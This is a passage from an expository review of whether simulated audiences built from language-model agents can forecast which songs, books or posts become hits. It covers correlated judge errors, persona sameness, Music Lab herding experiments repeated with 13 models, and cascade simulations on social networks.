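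A record label that used such descriptions as personas would probably start with less accurate personas for rap fans than for metal fans. It isn't clear whether the models or the catalogue information they received caused this difference, and 64 employees of a music company are unlikely to be typical listeners. Sguerra and colleagues also used the descriptions to recommend songs. With two of the three models, descriptions that listeners had rated higher led to only slightly better recommendations, and with the third they led to no improvement. The recommendations also worked better for people who liked popular songs. A listener may therefore find a persona accurate even though it predicts poorly what they will play next, particularly if their taste is unusual.

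### How many judges a panel is worth

A panel of 1,000 agents can provide little information if the agents make the same mistakes. An agent's error is the difference between its rating of a work and the rating that the person it represents would give. The correlation between two agents' errors over many works, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always err together. Agents that dislike a film because the people they represent dislike it are making no error, so agreement among those people doesn't raise ρ.

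Averaging n unrelated errors divides their variance by n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the variance by (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n instead. The average is then only as precise as that of a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 agents with ρ = 0.5, the effective number of judges is 1,000 ÷ 500.5, or about 2. With ρ = 0.1, it is 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about 10. The effective number approaches 1 ÷ ρ as n grows, so even a million agents would be equivalent to only about 2 judges in the first case and 10 in the second.

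Rating every work one star too high changes neither ρ nor the ranking. The harmful errors vary from one work to the next. For example, Jung and An's prompted headline model favored headlines phrased as questions, and any number of personas running on that model could have inherited this bias.

Researchers have measured ρ for models that judge questions with accepted answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two answers to a prompt.

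| Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, each with two kinds of prompt | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading commercial models | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: the same six and five open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

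In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, so adding the other eight models barely improved accuracy.

None of these judges had personas or judged taste, so the figures don't apply directly to a simulated audience. Judgments may well be more correlated in a panel that runs on one model than in a panel of different models. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two copies of a model that differed only in the random starting point of their fine-tuning, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

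Ignoring ρ also makes results look more certain than they are. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote as independent, up to 28% of their comparisons were statistically significant but lost that significance when they counted each test item once. A company makes the same mistake when it reports a preference among 1,000 agents as if it had polled 1,000 people.

### Why niche works suffer

Suppose 100 listeners rate two songs from 1 to 5 and buy only what they rate 5. Ten of them give a noisy experimental song a 5 and the other ninety give it a 2, for an average of 2.3. Everyone gives a pleasant pop song a 3. The pop song has the higher average but sells nothing, while the experimental song sells ten copies. With an accurate panel, any label could see this by checking the individual ratings as well as the average.

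If the agents converge, so that each rating moves four fifths of the way towards the song's average, the ten fans' ratings fall from 5 to 2.84 and the others rise from 2 to 2.24. The average is still 2.3, but the label can no longer tell from the ratings that the song has fans. A simulated society could make this worse. If agents recommend only songs they rate 4 or higher, nobody recommends the experimental song, whereas ten real fans might have brought it many more.

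The same quality in a story seems to repel some real readers and attract others. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), participants compared stories by people with stories by language models and enjoyed the model's story more 67% of the time. They also judged which story was kitschier, but they understood the word differently. Among those who took kitsch to mean bad art, 91% enjoyed the model's story more when they found the human story kitschier, but only 29% did when they found the model's story kitschier. Among those who associated kitsch with fluency, the share was 52% when they found the human story kitschier and 80% when they found the model's story kitschier. A persona that lists a reader's age and job doesn't show which kind of reader she is, so a model will probably give the same answer for both kinds.

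### Where the sameness comes from

Many researchers blame this narrow range of taste on the training that turns a language model into an assistant. A base model has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it on examples of requests and good answers, and preference training then rewards the answers that raters prefer. Rewarding what most raters like might well leave a model with a single, widely agreeable taste.

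Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured how far apart different personas lay in a model's internal activity while it answered questions about taste and lifestyle, and compared base models with their trained versions. As they added details to the personas, the distances shrank by 59% in a trained Qwen model and by about 35% in its base version. For a Llama model the figures were 55% and 29%. Training increased the shrinkage, but more than half of it already occurred in the base models.

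In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) followed two families of models through their training. Each model answered each of 100 open questions 50 times, and its answers to the same question were already very similar after instruction tuning, before any preference training. The researchers then instruction-tuned a base model on examples that included the metaphor "time is a sandwich", but 48% of the metaphors it produced about time still compared time to a river. By contrast, a single example of a metaphor the model already favoured made that metaphor much more common. The instruction tuning seems to have brought out preferences that the base model already had. The study is about writing, and a model that writes much the same thing every time could conceivably still vary in its judgements.

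Hossain and colleagues tested judging directly by training three small open models with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards. The correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This gives little reason to think that preference training alone causes judges to make similar errors, though the researchers trained only small add-ons to the models, and the far heavier training at the leading companies might have a different effect.

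Overlapping training data is another plausible cause. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models, so the cause of the shared mistakes isn't peculiar to one company. It could be the data, but it could equally be similar training methods or similar ability. Fortier and colleagues found in a preliminary check that a metaphor's frequency in the training data didn't by itself predict whether the models favoured it.

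Thin personas are the easiest cause to test, but adding detail has mostly not helped. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had agents predict whether marketing emails would get many clicks or few. Agents given only an age and a gender were right 70% of the time, compared with 59% for agents given detailed customer profiles written by a model and 50% for agents with no persona. A profile invented by a model adds no new facts about the customers. The interviews collected by Park, Zou and colleagues did improve accuracy, presumably because the words came from the people being simulated.

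### What might help

Training a model specifically to play characters seems to make the problem worse. Xiao and colleagues found that coverage fell from 0.47 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 in CoSER-Llama-8B, a version fine-tuned on characters from literature. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after similar fine-tuning and to 0.38 in a version that also had reinforcement learning. These models were trained on fictional characters, so the result isn't evidence against training on real people's choices, which worked well on headlines.

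Choosing more varied personas helps more with writing. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a program repeatedly rewrite personas to make them less alike, then asked a model for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a tin can. Its answers were 79% more diverse than without personas, and nearly all were valid. But the personas that lay furthest apart were highly untypical. Only 0.2% of the personas in the researchers' pool lay close to one of them, compared with 59% for a random set and 90% for a set chosen to cover the pool. Extreme personas are fine for brainstorming, but an audience made of them would represent almost nobody, so the label would do better to choose personas for coverage and weight each by how many real listeners resemble it.

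Combining models makes their errors more independent if the models really differ. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, the larger panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of three leading models alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%), as the small models made more mistakes, though different ones. Kohli tried several cleverer ways of counting votes, but they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with the right answers available to set the weights.

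Base models keep personas more distinct. One of them, Qwen3-8B, had the best result in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' comparisons of groups, but its correlation was still weak, at 0.30 on social and political opinions. Xiao and colleagues excluded base models from their study because they don't reliably follow a persona, and Fortier and colleagues got base models to converge through prompting alone.

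Grounding agents in what real people have said is the best-supported method. Interviews brought the ratings of Wang and Siu's agents closer to the spread of real people's ratings, although outright rejections remained rare. Interviews for testing a novel would have to cover what people read and why they give up on books.

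## Do interacting agents make hits the way interacting people do?

Even a panel with exactly the right tastes would not show how people behave when they can see one another's choices. Sociologists have studied this by giving several groups of people the same songs and letting each group produce its own hits. Researchers have now repeated the experiment with language models, so we can compare a simulated society with a real one.

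### Music Lab

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab where 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could download 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose songs to listen to from a list of band and song names, rated each one from one star to five, and could then download it. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an independent world or one of eight influence worlds. Participants in the independent world saw only the names, while those in the influence worlds also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every download count started at zero.

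The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, they arranged the songs in a grid, in a new random order for each participant, so the download counts influenced choices only weakly. The second time, they listed the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded first in the influence worlds, which strengthened the influence.

In both experiments, seeing the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality, from 0 when every song gets the same number of downloads to nearly 1 when one song gets them all. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji, Chen and Macy reanalyse the data for comparison with agents. They calculate a coefficient of about 0.19 when people chose independently. It was 0.15 higher than that under weak influence and 0.31 higher under strong influence.

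The hits also differed from world to world. A song that was very popular in the independent world seldom flopped, and a very unpopular one seldom became a hit, but the rest could finish at almost any rank. The researchers had assigned listeners to worlds at random, so tastes were much the same in each. Salganik and colleagues therefore conclude that even an expert who knew everything about the songs and the listeners could not have predicted the results exactly. They add that hits look obvious in retrospect because everyone in a given world seems to agree about them.

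The independent world was as good a panel as a record label could hope for, because real listeners from the right audience judged the finished songs. A song's share of downloads there correlated at 0.74 with its share in the influence worlds under weak influence, and at 0.56 under strong influence. A simple forecast based on this panel would therefore account for about 55% of the variation in success under weak influence and 31% under strong influence (the squares of the correlations). This is roughly the most that a panel of simulated listeners could achieve, even if their tastes matched those of real listeners.

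The effect also appears outside music. In *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment on a website where 10,657 users voted for computer-generated pictures of hybrid animals. Here too, showing users the votes produced a few big winners that were hard to predict. It also led some worlds to develop local trends that departed from the usual favourites.

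### Influence on what people try

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) splits each Music Lab download into two decisions: whether to try a song and whether to download it after listening. A song's popularity affected only the first decision. Participants tried fewer than four of the 48 songs on average, so the download counts mostly helped them decide where to start.

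If that is right, the influence should disappear when people can try everything. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Antenore and colleagues that used only ten songs and found no evidence of social influence. But it took place in a supervised computer laboratory, where people may have listened more carefully than they would at home.

An item's position in a list matters too, and it had twice as much effect as social influence in work by Hogg and Lerman that Epstein and colleagues cite. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) uses a mathematical model of Music Lab to show that if the site put the best songs first instead of the most popular, social influence would still produce blockbusters, but they would be the same songs nearly every time. The platform would first have to find out which songs are best, but the result means that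 a platform partly controls how much a song's success depends on chance. So a label can't forecast a song's success on a streaming service without knowing how the service orders its songs.

### Whether the better song recovers

A song that leads by luck might keep its lead or lose it as more people try the alternatives. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested this on 12,207 people by inverting the popularity ranking in two worlds after a start-up period. The most popular song swapped places and download counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the 47th, and so on. Some songs kept their false popularity, but the best ones recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, so a misleading chart seems to be bad for the whole market.

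Van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed these data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. The swap had put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs, judging by popularity among people who couldn't see the counts. The better song then gained ground in all 20. In the most extreme pair, the better song was already getting more downloads than its rival among the second half of the later participants, 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

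He also divided the downloads in each of the original 16 influence worlds into an earlier and a later half, and compared each half with the ranking in the independent world. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the later downloads matched this measure of intrinsic appeal better than the earlier ones did. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.57 to 0.66 under strong influence. In the remaining world, a song that did not stand out elsewhere kept outselling the song that came first in all the other worlds.

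Van de Rijt considers the correction nearly complete by the end of both experiments, though this describes the weak-influence worlds better than the strong-influence ones. Even people who choose independently don't reproduce the ranking perfectly. In samples of a similar size, their later choices would have correlated with it at 0.79 in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second. Under strong influence, the correlation remained about 0.09 below that benchmark. This doesn't really conflict with Salganik and colleagues, who looked at total downloads, which include the early mistakes. Totals matter most to a label that earns its money in the first few weeks, while the direction of later choices matters more to a publisher hoping to keep a novel in print for decades.

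Whether a lucky lead lasts depends on how strongly people respond to it. For the worse of two songs to keep its lead, each new listener must be at least as likely to choose it as previous listeners were:

probability that the next listener chooses the worse song ≥ its share of past choices

Suppose only 15% of people would choose the worse song if they couldn't see the counts, but 19 of the first 20 listeners (95%) happen to choose it. If newcomers weigh their own taste and the song's popularity equally, they choose it 55% of the time, halfway between 15% and 95%. Because 55% is less than 95%, the song's share falls, which makes later listeners less likely to choose it, and the share falls further.

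The correction can be very slow. Let w be the weight that newcomers give to popularity, and n the number of listeners so far. In this simple model, the gap between the song's share and 15% shrinks on average in proportion to n^(−(1 − w)). The share drops to 55% after about 80 listeners if w = 0.5, but only after about 20,000 if w = 0.9. A cascade that would eventually correct itself can therefore last longer than the period in which a song sells.

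In all six earlier experiments that van de Rijt reviewed, people followed others too little to keep an inferior option ahead. He then ran a longer experiment in which people chose between the options in seven pairs, including wallpapers, artworks and pieces of music. The option that people preferred when choosing alone won every time. But his argument assumes that unpopular options remain easy to find and lose no value by being unpopular. The first assumption fails for a song that radio stations don't play, and the second fails for a book that people read to discuss with friends.

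### The same experiment with 168,480 agents

Hashemi and colleagues repeated Music Lab with 13 language models. Five of them are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For each model, the researchers created one independent world with 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds with 720 agents each. Influence was weak in eight of the 16 and strong in the other eight. In total, the study used 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 across all models.

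Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres of music. The agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, such as "Moonlight Laundry" and "Cactus in the Rain", and picked four. It then read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. In the influence worlds, the prompts for both steps included the number of recommendations each song had received, which the program updated after every agent. Under strong influence, the titles also appeared in order of popularity. The agents had no other contact. The independent world is thus a simulated panel, whereas the influence worlds are very simple simulated societies.

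A song's market share is its number of recommendations divided by the total for all songs in the same world. The researchers calculated two main measures from these shares.

Divergence shows how far an influence world departs from what agents choose when they can't see the counts. If p is a song's share in the influence world and q its share in the independent world, the divergence is the sum over all songs of p × ln(p ÷ q), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 if the shares are identical. (The researchers first add half a recommendation to every song's count, so that a song nobody recommended doesn't make the result infinite.)

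Unpredictability shows how much the influence worlds differ from one another. It is the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and then over all songs. Here is an example with three songs and two influence worlds:

| Song | Independent world | World 1 | World 2 | Difference between worlds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
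| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| C | 20% | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

The unpredictability is (0.40 + 0 + 0.40) ÷ 3, or about 0.27. The divergence is 0.04 in World 1, where the best-liked song wins by slightly more than it should, and 0.27 in World 2, where the least-liked song wins.

Unpredictability is a much smaller number because, with 48 songs, the average share is only about 2.1%. Under strong influence it averaged 0.0239 across the 13 models, so a song's share typically differed by 2.4 percentage points from one world to another. Turning one world's results into another's would require moving 57% of the recommendations to different songs. The figure is about 7% between two random halves of an independent world.

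### How strongly the agents herded

The agents' divergence averaged about nine times the human level under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The ratio fell because sorting the list by popularity affected people more than agents. Sorting increased the agents' divergence by 65%, so it must have more than tripled the human figure. A likely reason is that people rarely look through a whole list of 48 songs. Even when the order was random, they favoured songs near the top, whereas most models chose about equally from every position. Sorting changes which songs people notice, but an agent has every title in its prompt in either case, and the number beside each title already has a large effect on its choice.

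The agents are probably not nine times as suggestible as people, though. Their independent choices were already concentrated on fewer songs, with a Gini coefficient of 0.45 compared with 0.19 for people. The divergence formula also heavily weights hits that hardly anyone would have chosen independently. A song that goes from 2% to 10% adds 0.16 to the sum, while one that goes from 0.1% to 10% adds 0.46. The gap between agents and people is smaller for unpredictability, which doesn't have this problem. Models without reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people, and reasoning models were on average modestly more unpredictable.

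The models also differed greatly from one another. Those without reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. OpenAI's GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. All 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence, but three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

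Models with higher scores on a general intelligence index also tended to diverge less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence. Most of the high-scoring models were reasoning models, so the data can't separate the effect of general intelligence from that of reasoning. GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model with a low score, diverged about as much as models without reasoning. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks like this one to decline as models improve. That would help an automated judge but not necessarily a simulated audience, because real listeners follow one another and agents that ignored the counts would never produce a cascade.

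Popularity also seems to affect how agents judge songs after reading the lyrics. Krumme and colleagues found that the counts affected only which songs people tried, but Hashemi and colleagues report that agents gave more favourable verdicts to songs with an early advantage. When agents could read 12 lyrics instead of four, average divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, but unpredictability fell only from 0.0239 to 0.0201. Letting agents read all 48 would show how much herding remains when they no longer have to choose what to read.

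Cascades also occur when agents give ratings. Hashemi and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhong and colleagues in which 100 agents rated a film one after another and could see the average of the earlier ratings. This average anchored later ratings.

### The first thirty agents

If early luck determines which songs become hits, the first few choices should predict the later ones. Hashemi and colleagues correlated each song's share among the first 30 agents with its share among all later agents in the same world. They also correlated each song's share in the influence worlds with its share in the independent world, a measure of its intrinsic appeal.

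| Population | Intrinsic appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Intrinsic appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Under weak influence, the first 30 people were a poor guide to later downloads, and intrinsic appeal was a good one. For 12 of the 13 models, however, the first 30 agents were a better guide than intrinsic appeal, even under weak influence. Under strong influence, the first 30 participants were the better guide for people and for all 13 models.

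In the extreme case of Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents determined almost the entire outcome, and the preferences agents showed when they couldn't see the counts had little effect. A record label that ran one such world with 720 agents would learn little more than it would from the first 30.

High figures for the first 30 agents can occur without herding. If agents have very similar tastes, any 30 of them will resemble the rest, even if none can see what the others chose. Similar tastes may explain much of the result for GPT-5, but they can't explain the result for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5, intrinsic appeal also predicted popularity very well, with a correlation of 0.89 under weak influence.

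### Whether agents correct their mistakes

Hashemi and colleagues also split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, as van de Rijt had done with people's downloads. The later recommendations were closer to intrinsic appeal in some worlds and further from it in others, and under strong influence the average change was near zero. People's later downloads had been closer to intrinsic appeal in 15 of 16 worlds.

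An average near zero can have different causes. GPT-5 agents may have had little to correct because they followed intrinsic appeal from the start, but Gemma 3 4B agents had a great deal to correct under strong influence. The worlds also ran for a fairly short time. If agents give popularity a weight of 0.9, as in the slow example with two songs, a run of 720 agents would end long before an early mistake had disappeared. Hashemi and colleagues accept that their cascades might correct themselves over a longer run.

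Other research makes it plausible that language models' mistakes are more persistent. Hashemi and colleagues cite work by Qu and colleagues in which other agents' wrong answers misled models more than right answers corrected them. That work used questions with correct answers, however, so its findings may not apply to songs, which have none.

### Why the comparison with people is rough

The agents read lyrics, while the people in Music Lab listened to music. If a few lines of text give an agent only a faint preference, even a small popularity count could outweigh it. Giving the agents audio might not help yet. Hashemi and colleagues cite an earlier test in which three of five audio models did about as well when researchers replaced the music with noise or an unrelated track.

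The task was also different. People downloaded songs for themselves, while agents decided whether to recommend songs to others. It makes sense to consider earlier recommendations when judging what other people would enjoy, so some of the agents' greater herding may be a reasonable response to their task.

Every agent in a world ran on the same model. Their personas gave them different favourite genres, but the agents probably all shared the model's tendency to follow the counts. A human crowd also includes people who ignore the charts and some who avoid whatever is popular. A mixture of models might follow the counts less uniformly, but Hashemi and colleagues didn't test one.

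Each agent acted only once, with no conversation and no memory of earlier rounds. Music Lab's participants couldn't talk to each other either, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But neither experiment tests what happens when one listener tells another why a song is good. The agents in the harbour ballad example changed their minds because of a comment, which can include details that a count leaves out, such as that the song is about a boat.

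A matched human experiment would remove many of these doubts. Researchers could give people the same 48 titles and lyrics, have them read four, and ask which they would recommend. Until someone does this, the nine-fold and four-fold differences could be due to the design as well as the agents. The comparisons among the 13 models are more reliable because all the models had the same songs and task.

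### Forecasting a spread of outcomes

When chance partly decides which works become hits, a good simulation should return a range of outcomes and estimate how likely each is. Suppose a label runs 100 simulated worlds with two of its songs among the 48. The first song gets about 4% of recommendations in every world. The second gets 0.5% in 80 worlds and 18% in the other 20. Both average about 4%, but the second is a much riskier investment. A small label that needs to recover its costs should release the first, while a large one that relies on occasional hits may prefer the second.

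This advice is good only if the spread is the right width. If agents herd more than people do, both songs will look like gambles, and the small label will see no reason to prefer the first. If they herd less, the second song will look reliably mediocre, and the large label will miss its chance. The width can also be right by accident, because overly similar tastes make the worlds too alike and too much herding makes them too different. These errors could cancel out and still leave the wrong songs at the top.

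A builder could adjust the width, for example by showing the counts less prominently until the simulated worlds differ as much as human ones. But the models that came close to people under strong influence were still too unpredictable under weak influence, so a setting that works for a ranked chart may fail for a shuffled playlist. The builder would also need to know how much human worlds differ. Music Lab can supply that figure for its own website, but a real market runs only once. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where marketing, critics and the media all play a part, so the spread in Music Lab is probably too narrow for a real release. (Checking the width would take real results for many works, with several simulated runs of each.)

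The label can also wait and make its forecast from the first real listeners' choices. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) describes algorithms that forecast Music Lab's winners and their market shares from very early data in each world. The choices of the first 30 people account for about 52% of the variation in later success in the strong-influence worlds, but only 10% in the weak-influence worlds. Intrinsic appeal accounts for 31% in the strong-influence worlds and 55% in the weak-influence worlds. Early data is therefore most useful on services that rank songs by popularity.

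The early listeners have to be on the service where the song will compete, because the favourites of thirty people in a separate test would not influence anyone else. Once the label has a few days of real counts, it could start its simulated society from those instead of from zero, so that real listeners rather than the first 30 agents choose the early leaders.

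## Can a simulation predict how far a work will spread?

Everyone in Music Lab could choose from all 48 songs, but on a social network, most people only come across a song if someone they follow shares it or the platform puts it in their feed. How far it spreads depends on how many people see each share and how many of them pass it on. Whether they pass it on depends only partly on whether they like it. They may be too embarrassed to post a song they love, or may post one they hate in order to mock it.

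### Small errors in the sharing rate

Suppose each share of the harbour ballad reaches 60 people who haven't seen it before, and 1.5% of them share it. Each sharer then leads to an average of 0.9 new sharers. Call this number R. A single initial sharer, or seed, leads to R new sharers, who lead to R × R more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the expected total, including the seed, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

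With R = 0.90, the label can expect 10 sharers. If 1.58% of the people who see the song share it instead of 1.5%, R is 0.95 and the expected total is 20. An error of about 6% in R therefore doubles the forecast. The two sharing rates differ by less than one listener in a thousand, and a survey would need more than 80,000 real listeners to measure the rate that precisely. The closer R is to 1, the worse the problem becomes:

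| True R | Expected sharers | Forecast if the estimate of R is 5% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 400 |

If R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the song can keep spreading until it runs out of new people.

Even a record label that knew R exactly couldn't predict how far a single seed would spread. If the number of new sharers each sharer brings in follows a Poisson distribution with mean R = 0.9, about 41% of seeds lead to no further shares. The total number of sharers, including the seed, averages 10 with a standard deviation of 30, so the label would have to average about 900 simulated runs to bring the standard error down to 1 sharer.

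### The shape of the network

The calculation above treats all sharers as alike, but some people have far more contacts than others. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) ran four political posts through simulated societies of 1,000 agents. In the prompt, they told each agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post and asked whether it would share it too. If an agent declined, they asked it again each time another account it followed shared the post.

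The researchers measured how many agents had to start with a post for it to reach at least half of the society. In a random network where agents had five contacts on average, this took between 5.9% and 20.6% of agents, depending on the post. Most posts spread more easily in a network with a few very well-connected hubs. But a post about the right to own a gun did unusually well in a sparse network, where agents averaged two contacts. It reached about 73% of agents there when only 1.6% started with it, while the reach of the other three posts grew only gradually. In a sparse network, a post's spread depends on agents who will share it after seeing it once. An agent that followed three accounts, one of which had shared the gun post, shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts.

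The agents didn't respond simply to the fraction of their contacts who had shared. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. A forecast that averaged over these differences was wrong about the final audience in the hub network by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. When the researchers measured the response separately for each number of contacts, a short calculation closely reproduced the full simulation. A builder can therefore question the agents once and then work out the spread on any network without further calls to the model. (The equations contain the same sum as the example above, so here too a small error in the agents' responses matters most near the tipping point.)

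This is a forecast of a simulation, and it has not been checked against human data. People with many contacts may behave differently from these agents. Baumann and Starnini cite research on Twitter in which highly connected users were less likely to share any given message, because more messages competed for their attention. A record label would also need a map of who follows whom among its listeners, which only the platform is likely to have.

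### What else is in the feed

The platform decides much of what people see. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 agents feeds of 40 real posts from X. When two news posts replaced posts at random positions, agents liked, reposted, commented on or followed news 0.23 times per feed. When the same two posts appeared in first and third place, agents did so 1.62 times per feed, about seven times as often. With four news posts at random positions, the rate was only 0.36.

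The agents' feeds didn't contain one another's posts, so this was in effect a panel. Each agent also received the whole feed in a single prompt, whereas a person scrolls and stops. The effect of position may therefore reflect how the model handles long prompts more than how people read. The researchers found that adding news had an effect in the same direction as in a study of people, but they made no such comparison for moving posts to the top. In Hashemi and colleagues' rerun of Music Lab, most models chose about equally from every position in the list.

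A song also competes with everything else in the feed. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated 558 agents based on real users of the Chinese platform Weibo and showed them between 7 and 33 posts at a time. The simulation started with 50 real posts, and the agents' own reposts and comments then circulated too. Compared with agents who saw about 7 posts, the odds that an agent would react to a given post were 35% lower with 10 posts, 53% lower with 18 and 73% lower with 33. Agents were also much more likely to react to posts that were already popular.

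These are general patterns that researchers expect from people, and a simulation without them would be hard to trust. But Peng and colleagues didn't try to reproduce the spread of any real post, and their results depended heavily on the prompt. With no information about what other users usually do, agents reposted less than 0.2% of the posts they saw. When the prompt described reposting as the typical way to react, they reposted 1.6% to 5.5%. Quoting a post with a comment, which also puts it in new feeds, became less common, so sharing as a whole rose by less than reposting did. Still, the change was much larger than the difference of 0.08 percentage points that doubled the ballad's forecast.

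### Why a realistic distribution of hits proves little

On real platforms, a few users and posts get most of the attention. *MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) found the same in a simulated society of 161 agents and 4,249 posts. The number of users who received a total of x likes, comments and reposts was roughly proportional to x^(−α), a pattern called a power law. In the simulation, α was 0.60, which means that ten times the engagement was about a quarter as common. This α is lower than on real networks.

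Very simple rules also produce power laws. In the branching example, if every song is identical and R is exactly 1, most songs stop after a few shares and a few reach huge audiences by luck. The number of songs with n sharers is then roughly proportional to n^(−1.5). A power law also appears when each newcomer follows existing users in proportion to how many followers they already have. Neither rule involves taste, language or differences in quality, so a simulated society that produces a power law may still be no help in predicting which song will be the hit.

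In MOSAIC, this pattern appeared even though the researchers had assigned personas and follow links at random. When they looked for what made some users and posts popular, they found that engagement didn't differ reliably by topic or by users' age, income or political views. Hobby and ethnicity had medium-sized effects that could have been chance, so the study was probably too small to rule out a role for them. The researchers suspect that some users became popular because the feed favoured accounts that agents already followed.

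Asking the agents why they ignored a post didn't help either, because 78% of their explanations were positive in tone. A record label that asked why nobody shared its song might get mostly positive answers.

The researchers also compared agents with 204 real people on whom they had based the personas. Each person and each agent reacted alone to the same 30 posts, so this part of the study used a panel. Agents and people averaged similar numbers of likes and comments, but people shared slightly more. Similar averages don't show that agents and people liked or commented on the same posts. Because R depends on shares, a small gap in shares matters more than a close match on likes.

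Simulations can also give conflicting results about a general pattern. Research on Twitter has found that false news spreads faster than true news. But in MOSAIC, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and no fact-checking, agents shared 450 true posts 84 times and 50 false ones only twice. Liu, Le and colleagues think the model's safety training may make agents wary of doubtful claims. When Yang and colleagues ran OASIS with a million agents, however, each of four invented news stories led to more posts on its subject than the true story it imitated. That run took up to a week on 24 high-end processors and compared only those four pairs of stories. The two teams used different models and measured different things, so either result could be a product of the simulation's design. A lurid thriller might spread in one simulator but not in another for reasons that have little to do with readers.

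### Replaying cascades that already happened

Reproducing a particular cascade is a harder test. Yang and colleagues replayed 198 rumours that had spread on Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users. They gave the agents the profiles, follow links, earlier posts and usual active hours of real users. They compared the simulated and real cascades on the total number of users, the largest number at any one step from the source, and the number of steps the rumour travelled, and found an error of about 30%.

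The simulated rumours travelled too few steps from person to person. A post can reach 500 people because a celebrity shares it once with all of them, or because it passes from friend to friend. The simulation reproduced the total number of users better than it reproduced long chains of sharing. This weakness matters because word of mouth is a main reason to simulate a society. The match on total users also comes from curves averaged over all the rumours, so an overestimate for one can cancel an underestimate for another. Removing the recommender greatly reduced the spread, which suggests that much of the result depends on how well the builder has imitated the platform.

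*MIDSim* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller errors. It simulated how news of a leak of reviewers' identities at a machine learning conference spread on Weibo, RedNote and Twitter. Its agents could come across posts through accounts they followed, notifications, recommendations or their own searches. The simulated total spread differed from the real total by 2% to 7%, depending on the platform and the model. On Twitter, older models that used fixed rules instead of language models were off by 22%, 62% and 93%.

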